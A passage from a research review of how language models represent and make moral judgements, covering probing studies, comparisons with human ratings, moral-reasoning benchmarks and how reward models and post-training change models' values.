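The word-count baseline makes the first result unsurprising. If "betrayed", "stole" and "tortured" appear only in the moral sentences, a program can sort most of the pairs using a list of such words, and a probe can do the same with any model that distinguishes common words. The order of the four rows also matches the order of the baselines, so the timing may show only how much each task depends on individual words. The figure of 5,000 steps is rough too, since it varied between 4,000 and 7,000 depending on which sentences were used to train the probe and which to test it.

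A transfer test provides better evidence that the model combines words. Each pair in the second set varied the motive, the person affected, the consequence or the roles. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three of these four kinds of pair and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost none of their contrasting words. In the finished model, the probe was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 59.8% for word counts.

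Word counting may be too weak a baseline because it treats "humiliate" and "hurt" as unrelated, whereas a language model represents them similarly because writers use them in similar ways. A probe that had learned to detect nasty words could therefore transfer without combining an act with its circumstances. Some of the pairs count against this explanation. Giving the last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger is better than giving it to a wealthy one, although hunger is the nastier condition. Transfer was at least 80% for each of the four kinds of pair, including this one. So the model probably does combine an act with its circumstances, at least within one sentence. These sentences do not test whether it can use information from several pages earlier, such as a remark that might determine whether Ruth's mother released her from the promise.

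The average cosine between the directions for the six foundations rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 at step 5,000, then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. The model seems to have first learned what morally charged sentences have in common, and later to have separated the different kinds slightly.

The same study also tested which kinds of writing teach these distinctions. Reblitz-Richardson trained separate versions of the copy from step 1,000 on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on a work by Darwin. Probe accuracy afterwards was 74% to 75% in all three versions, but they differed in how much random noise could be added to their representations before the probe failed. After adjustment for the overall size of the numbers in the representations, the version trained on bare statements tolerated roughly a quarter less noise than the others, though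 its difference from the fables version was only just statistically significant. Repetition may explain the lower tolerance better than the lack of a story does, because the model had nearly memorised the statements. The result is still a reason for caution about the advice that text should state a moral view openly, since a text that shifts a model's answers may leave its moral distinctions less robust.

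### Parts that serve every kind of judgement

A component that changes a model's moral answers need not be specific to morality. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, considered whether such a component responds to moral content, to judgements of any kind, or to the word "morally" in the prompt. A test that uses only moral prompts cannot distinguish these possibilities.

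They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a word or two and had five people check which standard each pair involved. Of the 227 pairs they kept, 80 were moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Another 107 involved prudence, manners, taste or evidence, such as inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip. The other 40 described things nobody had done, such as a harvest after steady rain or after drought. They ran the phrases, with and without "morally" at the end, through 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

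The team studied attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each pair, they ran the worse phrase through the model but replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase. If the answer moved towards approval, that head had an effect. In each model, they tested the ten heads that had seemed most related to morality on an older set of prompts.

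These ten heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. The ratio between the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. When the team replaced the heads' output with its average value, the models lost a median of 23% of their preference for the better phrase on moral pairs and 28% on the others. On 400 sentences from ETHICS, an older collection of moral scenarios, the loss was 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% when the team did the same to ten random heads.

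The heads contribute even when no one's conduct is at issue. Without the word "morally", they contributed as large a share when someone won or lost a raffle as when someone was prudent or rude. They seem to help the model identify something as good or bad, whatever the reason.

Liga and colleagues also examined features, the units that a tool called a sparse autoencoder finds when it breaks a representation into a small number of simpler parts. Many features that had looked moral were responding to the word "morally". Their activity on "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", which makes no moral sense, was 70% to 99% of their activity on moral phrases. When the team removed "morally" from a moral phrase, the features became nearly inactive. Other studies that use prompts of this form to find moral features may therefore be detecting the word rather than a moral concept. This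 concern applies less to the study by Yu and colleagues, who compared moral scenarios with breaches of convention. The sparse autoencoder also captured little of the difference between the two phrases in a pair, so the models may hold moral distinctions that it missed.

The models had information about which standard was at stake. After a few examples of phrases ending in "is a matter of", 81% to 92% of the time they gave the highest probability to the standard that people had chosen. This information also slightly affected their verdicts. In seven of the eight smaller models, removing the direction for moral words weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11% and the other preferences less or not at all.

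If a model makes moral judgements mostly with general machinery for evaluation and only a small specifically moral component, that is not obviously a defect. Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgement or apply a general one to moral cases. But this finding means that researchers who locate parts of a model that change its moral answers have less reason to conclude that it has a moral faculty.

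### When moral content affects other ratings

If a model uses the same parts for many kinds of judgement, one kind might interfere with another. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found that this happens in some models. They took 17 acts, from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling fake cancer drugs to desperate patients, and described each in four sentences with increasingly bad grammar. People's ratings of the act's morality and the sentence's grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

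Moral content distorted some models' ratings of grammar. One of them, Qwen2.5 7B, rated grammar on a scale from −10 to +10. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages, but −3.77 to a well-formed sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop. Across all sentences, its grammar ratings correlated at 0.72 with people's grammar ratings and at 0.45 with people's moral ratings.

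The interference went only one way, as grammar had almost no effect on the same model's moral ratings, which had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. This might reflect something about the model, but it could also result from the choice of sentences. Selling fake cancer drugs is a serious wrong, while three or four errors in a sentence are a minor fault. Grammar might have some effect on the moral ratings if the sentences described mild acts in very bad grammar.

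Cho and colleagues also asked models to rate the value of a watch or clock that appeared in a second set of sentences. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings followed the morality of the act (0.73) much more closely than the actual price (0.30). For example, it seemed to rate a nurse's watch as more valuable because the scene involved a kidney donation. This effect was more widespread than the one on grammar. Cho and colleagues found it in small commercial models such as GPT-5.4 nano, which rated grammar almost normally, but they did not see such confusion in the largest commercial models.

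The researchers ruled out the possibility that the model's representations of wicked and ungrammatical sentences correlate simply because both kinds of sentence are rare. The correlation remained when they used sentences that were equally predictable to the model, and it did not shrink in models with more parameters. They suspect that the training text causes it, because English speakers use "good" for deeds, meals and sentences alike, often with similar words around it. Base models already showed the correlation, which fits this idea, but no one altered the text to test it.

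The researchers reversed the moral direction in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, giving good acts the representation of bad ones and vice versa, because deleting the direction did not give reliable results. The model's grammar ratings then moved closer to people's, and the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Moral information had evidently been distorting these ratings, although reversing the direction is a rougher method than removing it.

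### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. A doctor's handwritten notes may reveal that she is left-handed, but her handedness plays no part in the diagnosis. Similarly, a model's representation of a passage contains a lot of information about the passage, most of which later layers may not use.

One result from Liga and colleagues illustrates the difference. A probe could tell which of the five standards a phrase involved 83% of the time, whether it used the output of the ten heads that had looked most moral or of ten random heads. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The random heads did far less to produce the verdicts, so being able to read this information from a component's output doesn't show what the component does.

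A probe can also score well without having found a moral concept. Each probe in Reblitz-Richardson's study of the six foundations had 2,049 adjustable numbers and was trained on 64 sentences. With so many more numbers than sentences, a probe can separate almost any two groups it is trained on, even groups chosen at random. It therefore has to be judged on new sentences, and the study had few of those. A perfect score on 16 new sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. If the moral sentences are also more emotional or dramatic than the neutral ones, high accuracy on new sentences of the same kind doesn't show which difference the probe detects.

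Changing a representation and observing the output is a better test of whether the model uses it, provided that the change is specific. In Ruth's case, researchers could find a direction that separates promises still in force from promises that someone has waived, remove it, and ask the model again whether she was wrong to sell. If the model then judged her wrong whether or not the promise had been waived, but judged thefts and insults as before, it had probably used that direction in reaching its original verdict. If nothing changed, the result would be inconclusive, because a model may store the same information in several places and use another copy.

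## How models' moral judgements compare with people's

Researchers need access to a model's parameters to study its representations, but they can question any model and compare its answers with people's. Most of these studies compare verdicts. Fewer examine the reasons given for a verdict, or change the details of a case to see whether models and people respond to the same facts.

### Verdicts with and without moral teaching

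In 2021, training on web text alone did not seem to teach a model to make good moral judgements. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presented Delphi, an 11-billion-parameter language model trained further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations. On new examples from the same collection, Delphi gave the correct judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading model of the period that had no such training. Delphi's judgements also varied with context. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as OK, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

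Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to teach machines moral sense explicitly. But their test counted a judgement as correct if it matched that of crowdworkers, and only Delphi had been trained to match them, so GPT-3 may have learned more about what people approve of than its answers showed.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, looked for such hidden knowledge in four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which labels a collection of moral claims without any human verdicts to learn from. One claim is "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and the label is True or False. The algorithm works as follows:

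1. It gives random labels to a few claims.
2. It picks a new claim, or one that already has a label, and proposes a label for it.
3. It looks for contradictions, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" both having the label True, and changes labels to remove them.
4. It computes a score for the whole set of labels and keeps the change if the score has risen. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, so that the search doesn't get stuck on a poor set of labels.
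5. It returns to step 2 with another claim.

The score is

score = Σ ln P(label | claim, all other claims with their labels) − penalty for contradictions

where the base model supplies the probabilities. Suppose the current labels imply that lying to a friend and stealing from a friend are wrong but cheating a friend is fine. After reading the first two, the base model gives the third label a low probability, so reversing it raises the score.

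Alizadeh and colleagues tested ICM on samples from the Norm Bank and from the ETHICS scenarios, which crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Britain had labelled. The table compares ICM with directly questioning the base models and their post-trained chat versions.

| Test and model | Base model, asked directly | Chat version, asked directly | Base model with ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm Bank, Llama 3.1 8B | just above 50% | about 8 points higher | at least 81% |
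| Norm Bank, Llama 3.1 70B | about 75% | about 8 points higher | above the chat version |
| ETHICS, everyday right and wrong, Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | in between | 86% |
| ETHICS, duty and justice, Llama 3.1 8B | about 58% | in between | about 80% |
| ETHICS, comparing outcomes, Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | in between | 60% |

Showing the chat versions many human-labelled examples before the question barely helped them on the Norm Bank. Only models the team had fine-tuned on human labels did as well as ICM.

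For simple verdicts, these results count against the 2021 conclusion. Base models contain a lot of information about what crowdworkers approve of, and it doesn't come from post-training. Alizadeh and colleagues also credit the models with latent moral reasoning, which the evidence doesn't establish. ICM finds whichever distinction makes the labels easiest to predict from one another. The distinction between acts people praise and acts they condemn could meet that criterion whether or not the model represents why people condemn them. Both collections were also public before developers trained these models, so the corpora may have included some of the claims with their labels. That might help explain why the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 67% to 96% on everyday right and wrong.

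The low scores for comparing outcomes also need careful interpretation. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of weighing consequences across several people. But in their own example, the model must judge which of two afternoons of hide-and-seek with a younger brother was more pleasant, the one in which he giggled or the one that tired him out enough for a nap. The two are so close that people might disagree.

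The team also tested the models on 8,094 claims about whether particular groups have particular human rights. Base models failed to affirm the right in 12.0% of cases, chat versions in 9.9% and ICM in 4.1%. All the models did better when the claim was that a group *should* have a right. The team interprets the failures as social bias, but some may accurately describe the rights people have in practice, since the groups include people from North Korea and the rights include freedom of movement.

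### The same verdict, different motives

Models' moral ratings often correlate highly with people's. Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's (cited in Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*). However, a correlation shows only that two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If people rate three acts 2, 3 and 4 and a model rates them 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, the correlation is perfect. Grizzard and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025, with a model's ratings correlating almost perfectly with people's but differing from them on most scenarios and covering a much narrower range.

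In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked whether models that agree with people about someone's character also agree about that person's motives. They used a published experiment about a fictional hospital. Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place, and a colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. In one version, Bauer says nothing. In the others, Bauer reports the fraud to the hospital's compliance department, an outside regulator or a national newspaper.

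Each participant read one version and rated Bauer on a six-point scale for 16 character traits and four possible motives: duty, a wish to help others, self-interest and hostility towards a colleague. In one sample, 125 people read that the events had just happened in their own team. In the other, 742 people read that they had heard about the events some time later. Wu and Dreher gave the same materials to five models. Each model answered 200 times per version under each framing, and each time the prompt assigned it an age, a gender and student or non-student status to match the human samples.

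The table shows how the average ratings changed when Bauer reported the fraud in any way instead of staying silent. The human figures come from the sample of 125.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
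| Wish to help | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

People and models both judged that reporting the fraud reflected well on Bauer and showed a sense of duty. But people rated his wish to help no higher when he reported it than when he kept quiet, and they rated his hostility higher. Every model rated his wish to help much higher when he reported it, and the models differed on hostility. Averaged over all the versions, the models rated the wish to help 1.13 points higher than people did and hostility 1.07 points lower.

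The link between motives and the overall judgement also differed. People who thought Bauer hostile tended to rate Bauer's character lower, but the two ratings were less closely related in four of the five models. The statistical evidence for this difference is less secure because the models often used the top of the scale. They gave the maximum rating on all three questions about duty in 45% to 71% of answers, depending on the model, and ratings that vary so little can't show a strong relationship with other ratings.

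People in the second sample also attributed 0.34 points less duty to Bauer than people in the first, while no model's ratings differed by more than 0.07 between the two framings. This comparison is weak because the first sample came from a university mailing list and a psychology magazine's website, and the second from an online panel whose members were on average 16 years older. The way people heard about the fraud may therefore not explain the difference.

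Most people probably know a colleague who did the right thing partly out of spite. The human ratings are compatible with that kind of motive, but the models' ratings mostly are not. This may be because published stories about whistleblowers are more admiring than staffroom gossip about them, or because post-training pushes models towards charitable readings. Wu and Dreher do not claim to know the cause, and they did not ask the models for their reasons. The ratings record the view of Bauer that accompanies a verdict, which may differ from whatever produced the verdict.

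### Harmless acts that people condemn

People sometimes condemn an act but cannot say why it is wrong. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding and study it using acts that break a taboo but hurt nobody. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5, on such cases. The models' judgements were similar to people's but slightly more lenient, and the models were less inclined to favour stopping the act. As with people, their ratings of wrongness followed how much an act was said to bother someone, not how much harm it was said to do.

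The researchers conclude that the structure of intuitive moral judgement can emerge from language alone. This is plausible if it refers only to the pattern of answers. People who write that something is disgusting often also write that it is wrong, so a model can learn to associate the two without feeling disgust. The result is still informative, because a model that had learned to treat only harmful acts as wrong would have judged the harmless taboo acts acceptable.

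In a second experiment, GPT-5 worked as an agent that could carry out requests. It consistently condemned the taboo acts but frequently helped with them. It always refused in a comparison case where the person had openly malicious intentions. The researchers describe this as a gap between judgement and action. Alternatively, GPT-5 may not treat its disapproval of a harmless act as enough reason to refuse. Its developers may also have trained it to refuse harmful requests and given little attention to merely distasteful ones.

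### Following a change in meaning

If a model's moral judgement depends on the facts of a scenario, it should change when a fact changes, even if nearly all the words stay the same. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of the scenarios behind the 0.95 correlation and changed their meaning with small edits, in some cases by replacing a single letter. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the changed versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions. The table gives some average ratings for people and for GPT-4o mini.

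| Original act | Changed act | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win | Running the course in a marathon to win | −2.51 → +1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 → −1.35 | +3.86 → +3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | −2.94 → +0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
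| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Setting traps to kill rats | −2.78 → +1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair across a busy intersection | Helping a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection | +3.32 → +1.76 | +3.76 → +3.60 |

Each model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more on the original scenarios, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the changed ones. People moved their ratings by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of that Llama model fine-tuned on about 10 million answers from psychology experiments.

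The marathon is the most damaging case, because the changed sentence is ordinary and the model still rated it as extremely unethical. Other changes produced nonsense, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. People disagreed much more about the changed acts, which makes their average ratings harder for any model to match. Some people may also have misread a sentence, as their rating for the man in the wheelchair suggests. However, the instructions to both people and models said that strange wording was not a mistake. All four models are old, and stronger ones were available even in 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. They do show that a model can reach a correlation of 0.97 on familiar scenarios and still ignore the word on which a case depends.

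Another test changes a detail that should not affect the moral judgement. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) rewrote 550 sentences from the ETHICS dataset, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", in 26 ways each, using "you", "she", a name or a phrase such as "as a man". Nine models classified each version as fair or unfair. The most accurate model, a version of Grok 4, was 19.6% more likely to classify sentences as fair when they were about one non-binary person, and 22.9% more likely to classify them as unfair when they were addressed to a group of men.

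Some of these changes may matter. A reader might take "as a man" to be part of the reason for deserving the raise, which would make the claim less fair. Nobody tested the 27 versions on people, who might also judge "you" more harshly than "I". A model can also give different verdicts on identical text by chance, so *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which alters posts from the "Am I the Asshole?" forum, runs each unaltered post several times to measure how often the verdict changes.

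### Wording and what goes unsaid

One explanation for such failures is that models generalise by similarity of wording. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, argue that this causes particular trouble with morality, because the words of a case often don't mention what makes it wrong. For example, "Ruth sold it in the spring" sounds innocent unless the reader knows that she had promised her mother she would keep it. In one of their collections, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" are both labelled violations of authority, although they share almost no vocabulary.

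Researchers trained BERT to sort cases by moral foundation and, for comparison, to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. With more training examples, its accuracy on new reviews kept improving and came close to perfect. Its accuracy on new moral cases hardly improved, even though it learned some of the training cases almost perfectly. The researchers conclude that a model will judge an unfamiliar case correctly only if it has learned a very similar one.

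Unreliable labels could produce the same result. Expelling a child from his own party was labelled as mainly a violation of authority, but another reader might have chosen care or fairness. More examples can't help a model predict a choice that people make inconsistently. BERT is also a very small model by current standards. Probes of OLMo-2 transferred from one kind of moral contrast to another even though the two had almost no contrasting words in common, which suggests that later models depend less on shared vocabulary.

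In a follow-up, *Pragmatic Inference for Moral Reasoning Acquisition*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on explanations that spelled out implied meaning. A larger model wrote the explanations in steps, such as what an ambiguous reply implied in its context and how it upheld or violated a moral foundation. The Llama models had to predict whether people would agree with the reply, disagree or be neutral. Their accuracy was 64% to 68%, compared with 8% to 50% without the explanations. Random guessing would give about 33%, so many of the comparison models had failed to learn the task, which exaggerates the gain. The larger model also had the correct verdict in its instructions when it wrote the explanations, so its text may have hinted at the answer.

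The researchers say that people learn the links between words and their social meaning through physical and social experience, which language models lack. One reply is that people also learn much of their morality from other people's words. Most people who think perjury is wrong have never seen anyone commit it. They heard about it from parents, teachers, newspapers or television dramas, and a corpus contains much similar instruction.

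This reply shows that words can carry moral knowledge, but not that words alone are enough. A child usually hears "that's not fair" while she is holding the toy and her brother is crying, and someone corrects her if she misapplies the phrase. Written text preserves few of these circumstances. Pretraining corrects the model only on its predictions of the next token. Post-training adds corrections to whole answers, which is somewhat closer to how the child is corrected. Whether judgement also requires her to feel something about her brother's tears is a separate question.

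### Recalled answers

A famous dilemma is a poor test of a model's moral reasoning because the training corpus already contains the answer. Philosophers have written for half a century about the runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, so the corpus includes the case, the usual verdicts, the standard objections and surveys of public opinion. A model's answer may be a good summary of that literature. A tester could check whether the model can do more by adding that the five people are already dead. Anyone following the facts would then leave the trolley alone, but a model reproducing the familiar discussion might still weigh five lives against one.

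A model can imitate moral reasons as easily as moral verdicts. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* classified the justifications of its 13 models by stage of moral development, on a scale that runs from avoiding punishment up to general ethical principles. Nearly all the justifications belonged to the top two stages, regardless of model size or prompt wording, and they varied little between dilemmas. People show roughly the reverse pattern. The small models seem more likely to have learned how high-minded justifications sound than to have developed morally beyond most adults. The researchers propose dilemmas in which the most principled-sounding answer leads to the wrong action.

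### Tests of competence

Google DeepMind's 2026 paper in *Nature*, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, treats imitation as one of three obstacles to showing that a model gives the right answer because of the right considerations. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, another obstacle is that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, some of them not moral. The third is pluralism, since a model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks instead of one stable standpoint. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and eight co-authors call for adversarial tests to expose imitation and confirmatory tests to find positive signs of competence. Their paper proposes these tests but does not report results.

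Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, also object that existing evaluations mostly check whether models match human judgements. The scenarios can make the task too easy, because a typical vignette contains little except the morally relevant facts and so doesn't test whether a model can pick them out. Kilov and colleagues therefore added new scenarios to test whether models and people could do this. In Zhu and Lazar's summary, the models performed at a human level or better under favourable conditions, but irrelevant details could still shift their judgements.

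The largest test of reasoning is MoReBench, which Chiu and colleagues released in 2025. It has 1,000 dilemmas, and philosophers wrote criteria for what a good analysis of each one should include. The criteria cover the considerations a model's response identifies, the logic of its argument, and whether its advice is useful and safe. Another model marks each criterion as met or unmet. Thirteen models scored between 63% and 75% on the 500 public dilemmas, which looks mediocre.

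Zhu and Lazar argue that the low scores come mostly from flaws in the test. A sensible answer to a dilemma doesn't mention every consideration, so they asked models to write lists of criteria, as the philosophers had done. On 100 of the cases, lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro included 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. They also had GPT-5.4 rewrite criteria that were too specific, such as those requiring a point to be expressed in a particular way. This changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score from 71% to 89%.

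The first result is good evidence that models can name the considerations that philosophers think relevant, but it doesn't show that they can tell which ones decide a case. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 54% when it had to analyse the dilemmas, yet its lists covered 86% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. This may be because a long list of generally sensible criteria covers most dilemmas. In the second result, after the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90%. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that small models reason better than people thought, but the new criteria may be too easy to satisfy. No philosopher wrote an analysis to be marked, so nobody knows what a good human score would be. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results leave open whether models judge for the right reasons.

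Models also did much of the marking and rewriting. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out that using a model to judge moral sensitivity is circular, since the judge needs the ability being tested. It instead proposes asking a model which features of a case matter morally, changing something irrelevant, and checking whether the model names the same features again. This method doesn't require a judge of correctness, but a model that overlooked the same morally important feature every time, such as a promise, would pass.

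## What later training keeps, changes and removes

Anyone who asks a chatbot for moral advice is talking to a post-trained assistant. Suppose Ruth promised her dying mother she would keep the house, but later sold it. She asks a chatbot whether to tell her brother about the promise, and it gently encourages her to. Comparing the assistant with its base model helps show whether that gentleness came from the corpus or from later training.

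That comparison can mislead in two ways. Alizadeh and colleagues found that base models often answer direct questions badly even when they contain the relevant knowledge, so a behaviour that first appears after post-training may draw on something the model already had. A base model may also have picked up an assistant's manner from its corpus, since some filters are more likely to keep web pages that resemble chatbot answers.

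Measuring representations avoids the first problem. Yu and colleagues found directions for five moral foundations in seven base models, then repeated their measurements on the post-trained versions. Post-training made the care foundation easier to pick out in one Llama model, made all five foundations harder to pick out in a Qwen model, and made little difference in a larger Llama model.

### Reward models and the values they start with

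Post-training often relies on a reward model, a program that scores possible answers, because people could not score every answer themselves. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train the reward model to give that answer the higher score. They then adjust the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers usually make the reward model by adapting an existing language model.

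In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward model keeps values from the language model it was built on. They used ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. Each one scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Members of the team had earlier used this method to compare two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preferences. The Llama-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based one to variants of "Love".

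To see whether this was part of a pattern, the team used psychologists' lists of words for agency (achieving one's own goals, as in "success" and "skills") and communion (forming and keeping relationships, as in "friends" and "love"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the team asked for the worst thing. This suggests that the rankings didn't just reflect familiarity, since a familiar word might rank high as an answer to either question.

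The difference was medium-sized, and communion words still outnumbered agency words in the Llama-based models' results. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens of a Llama-based model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for a Gemma-based model. The results for moral foundations are less clear. Gemma-based models favoured words for care when asked for the best thing and ranked them relatively low when asked for the worst, but they ranked words for loyalty and sanctity relatively high in both cases.

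Christian and colleagues then found the same difference between agency and communion in the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. It appeared in the probabilities the models gave to 82 nouns, even in the versions without instruction training, so it existed before anyone trained a reward model on preferences. Its cause is less clear, because the two companies' models differ in design as well as in training text.

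Training on more preference comparisons reduced the difference. When the team trained its own reward models with identical settings, the gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took around 100,000 comparisons. Models built on Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did, remained distinct after that many. Another group's pair of reward models still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group's method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

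A standard formula for this kind of training shows how the bias could reach an assistant:

P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, r the reward model's score, and β the strength of the training. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that, before this training, a model is three times as likely to advise Ruth to make peace with her brother as to enjoy her independence. If the reward model scores the first answer one point higher and β is 1, training multiplies that ratio by e, or about 2.7, so it becomes roughly eight to one. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a bias can enter twice, through the model being trained and through the reward model. If both come from the same model family, the two biases may reinforce each other.

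The claim that this happens in practice is based on the formula and the highest-scoring words, not on a comparison of assistants trained with different reward models. One-word answers are also very different from a paragraph of advice. The clearest finding is that a reward model, which is supposed to represent human preferences, also keeps preferences from its own pretraining.

### What training for helpfulness removes

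Later training can also remove a value. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model midtrained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. They trained one copy on 5,000 general requests and answers from the Dolly collection, including brainstorming, summaries and factual questions. They trained another copy on 5,000 programming exercises. They then tested both copies for compassion for animals and, more broadly, for moral reasoning under uncertainty.

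| Version of the model | Animal compassion (30 English questions) | Moral reasoning (67 English scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 60.2% | 58.0% |
| After general helpfulness examples | 35.7% | 46.4% |
| After programming examples | 65.2% | 71.9% |

The two trained copies' moral reasoning scores differ by 25.5 percentage points. Helpfulness training lowered the score by 11.6 points compared with the starting model.

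Even that drop is doubtful, because the two copies' overall scores were nearly equal when the researchers also ran the reasoning test in English, Malay and Hindi, with 67 scenarios in each language. They explain this mainly by the Hindi results. The programming copy answered Hindi questions in Hindi more often than the other copy did, and both wrote worse answers in Hindi than in English. But that can't explain why the gap on the English scenarios was only 2.8 points in this run, which is small enough to be chance.

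The result for animal compassion is more reliable. On 84 questions in other languages, the programming copy scored 48.6% and the helpfulness copy 22.9%, although all the post-training examples were in English. When asked how to manage feral horses on a farm, the helpfulness copy recommended fencing and culling from the air, gave a price per animal, and didn't mention the horses' suffering. The programming copy also suggested culling, but noted that culling raises ethical questions and is hard to do humanely, and it listed alternatives such as fertility control.

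Helpfulness training may have made the answers worse in general. In one scenario, someone admits to snapping at a grandmother with dementia who keeps repeating her questions, and the helpfulness copy's advice included the meaningless phrase "gently re-expressing connections adversely". That copy also scored 22% on the compassion test's control questions, against 56% for the starting model and 78% for the programming copy. Dolly contains truncated instructions and badly written answers, so a better collection might do less damage.

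The team repeated the comparison with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring answers, and used a different set of helpfulness prompts. Compassion scores fell to 15.4% after helpfulness training and 30.3% after programming training. Helpfulness training again lowered the score more, but this time programming training also halved it, so programming training doesn't reliably protect a value. The two copies had different reward models, which might explain some of the difference between them. Without a third subject, such as mathematics, it isn't possible to tell whether helpfulness training does unusual harm or programming training does unusually little.

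These results show that later training on a few thousand examples can undo much of what a model learned from a few thousand documents. Concern for a grieving daughter or a frightened child is probably harder to remove, because it appears in an enormous amount of ordinary writing.

### Losing the opposing view

A lower score could mean that the model has lost a value or that it has stopped showing it unprompted. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested these two possibilities separately. They used everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each expressing one side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. In Ruth's case, an individualist might say that the decision to sell was hers alone, while a collectivist might say that she should have asked the family first.

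The researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose one side, then tested them on new questions. When trained on example answers, the copies soon chose that side almost every time, but they also became worse at taking the other side when a prompt told them to. They became worse at this even for decisions about work and family, which the training questions had not covered. Their ability to argue for the other side in their own words lasted longer. Some copies could still do so after they stopped selecting that side's option, but further training weakened this ability too.

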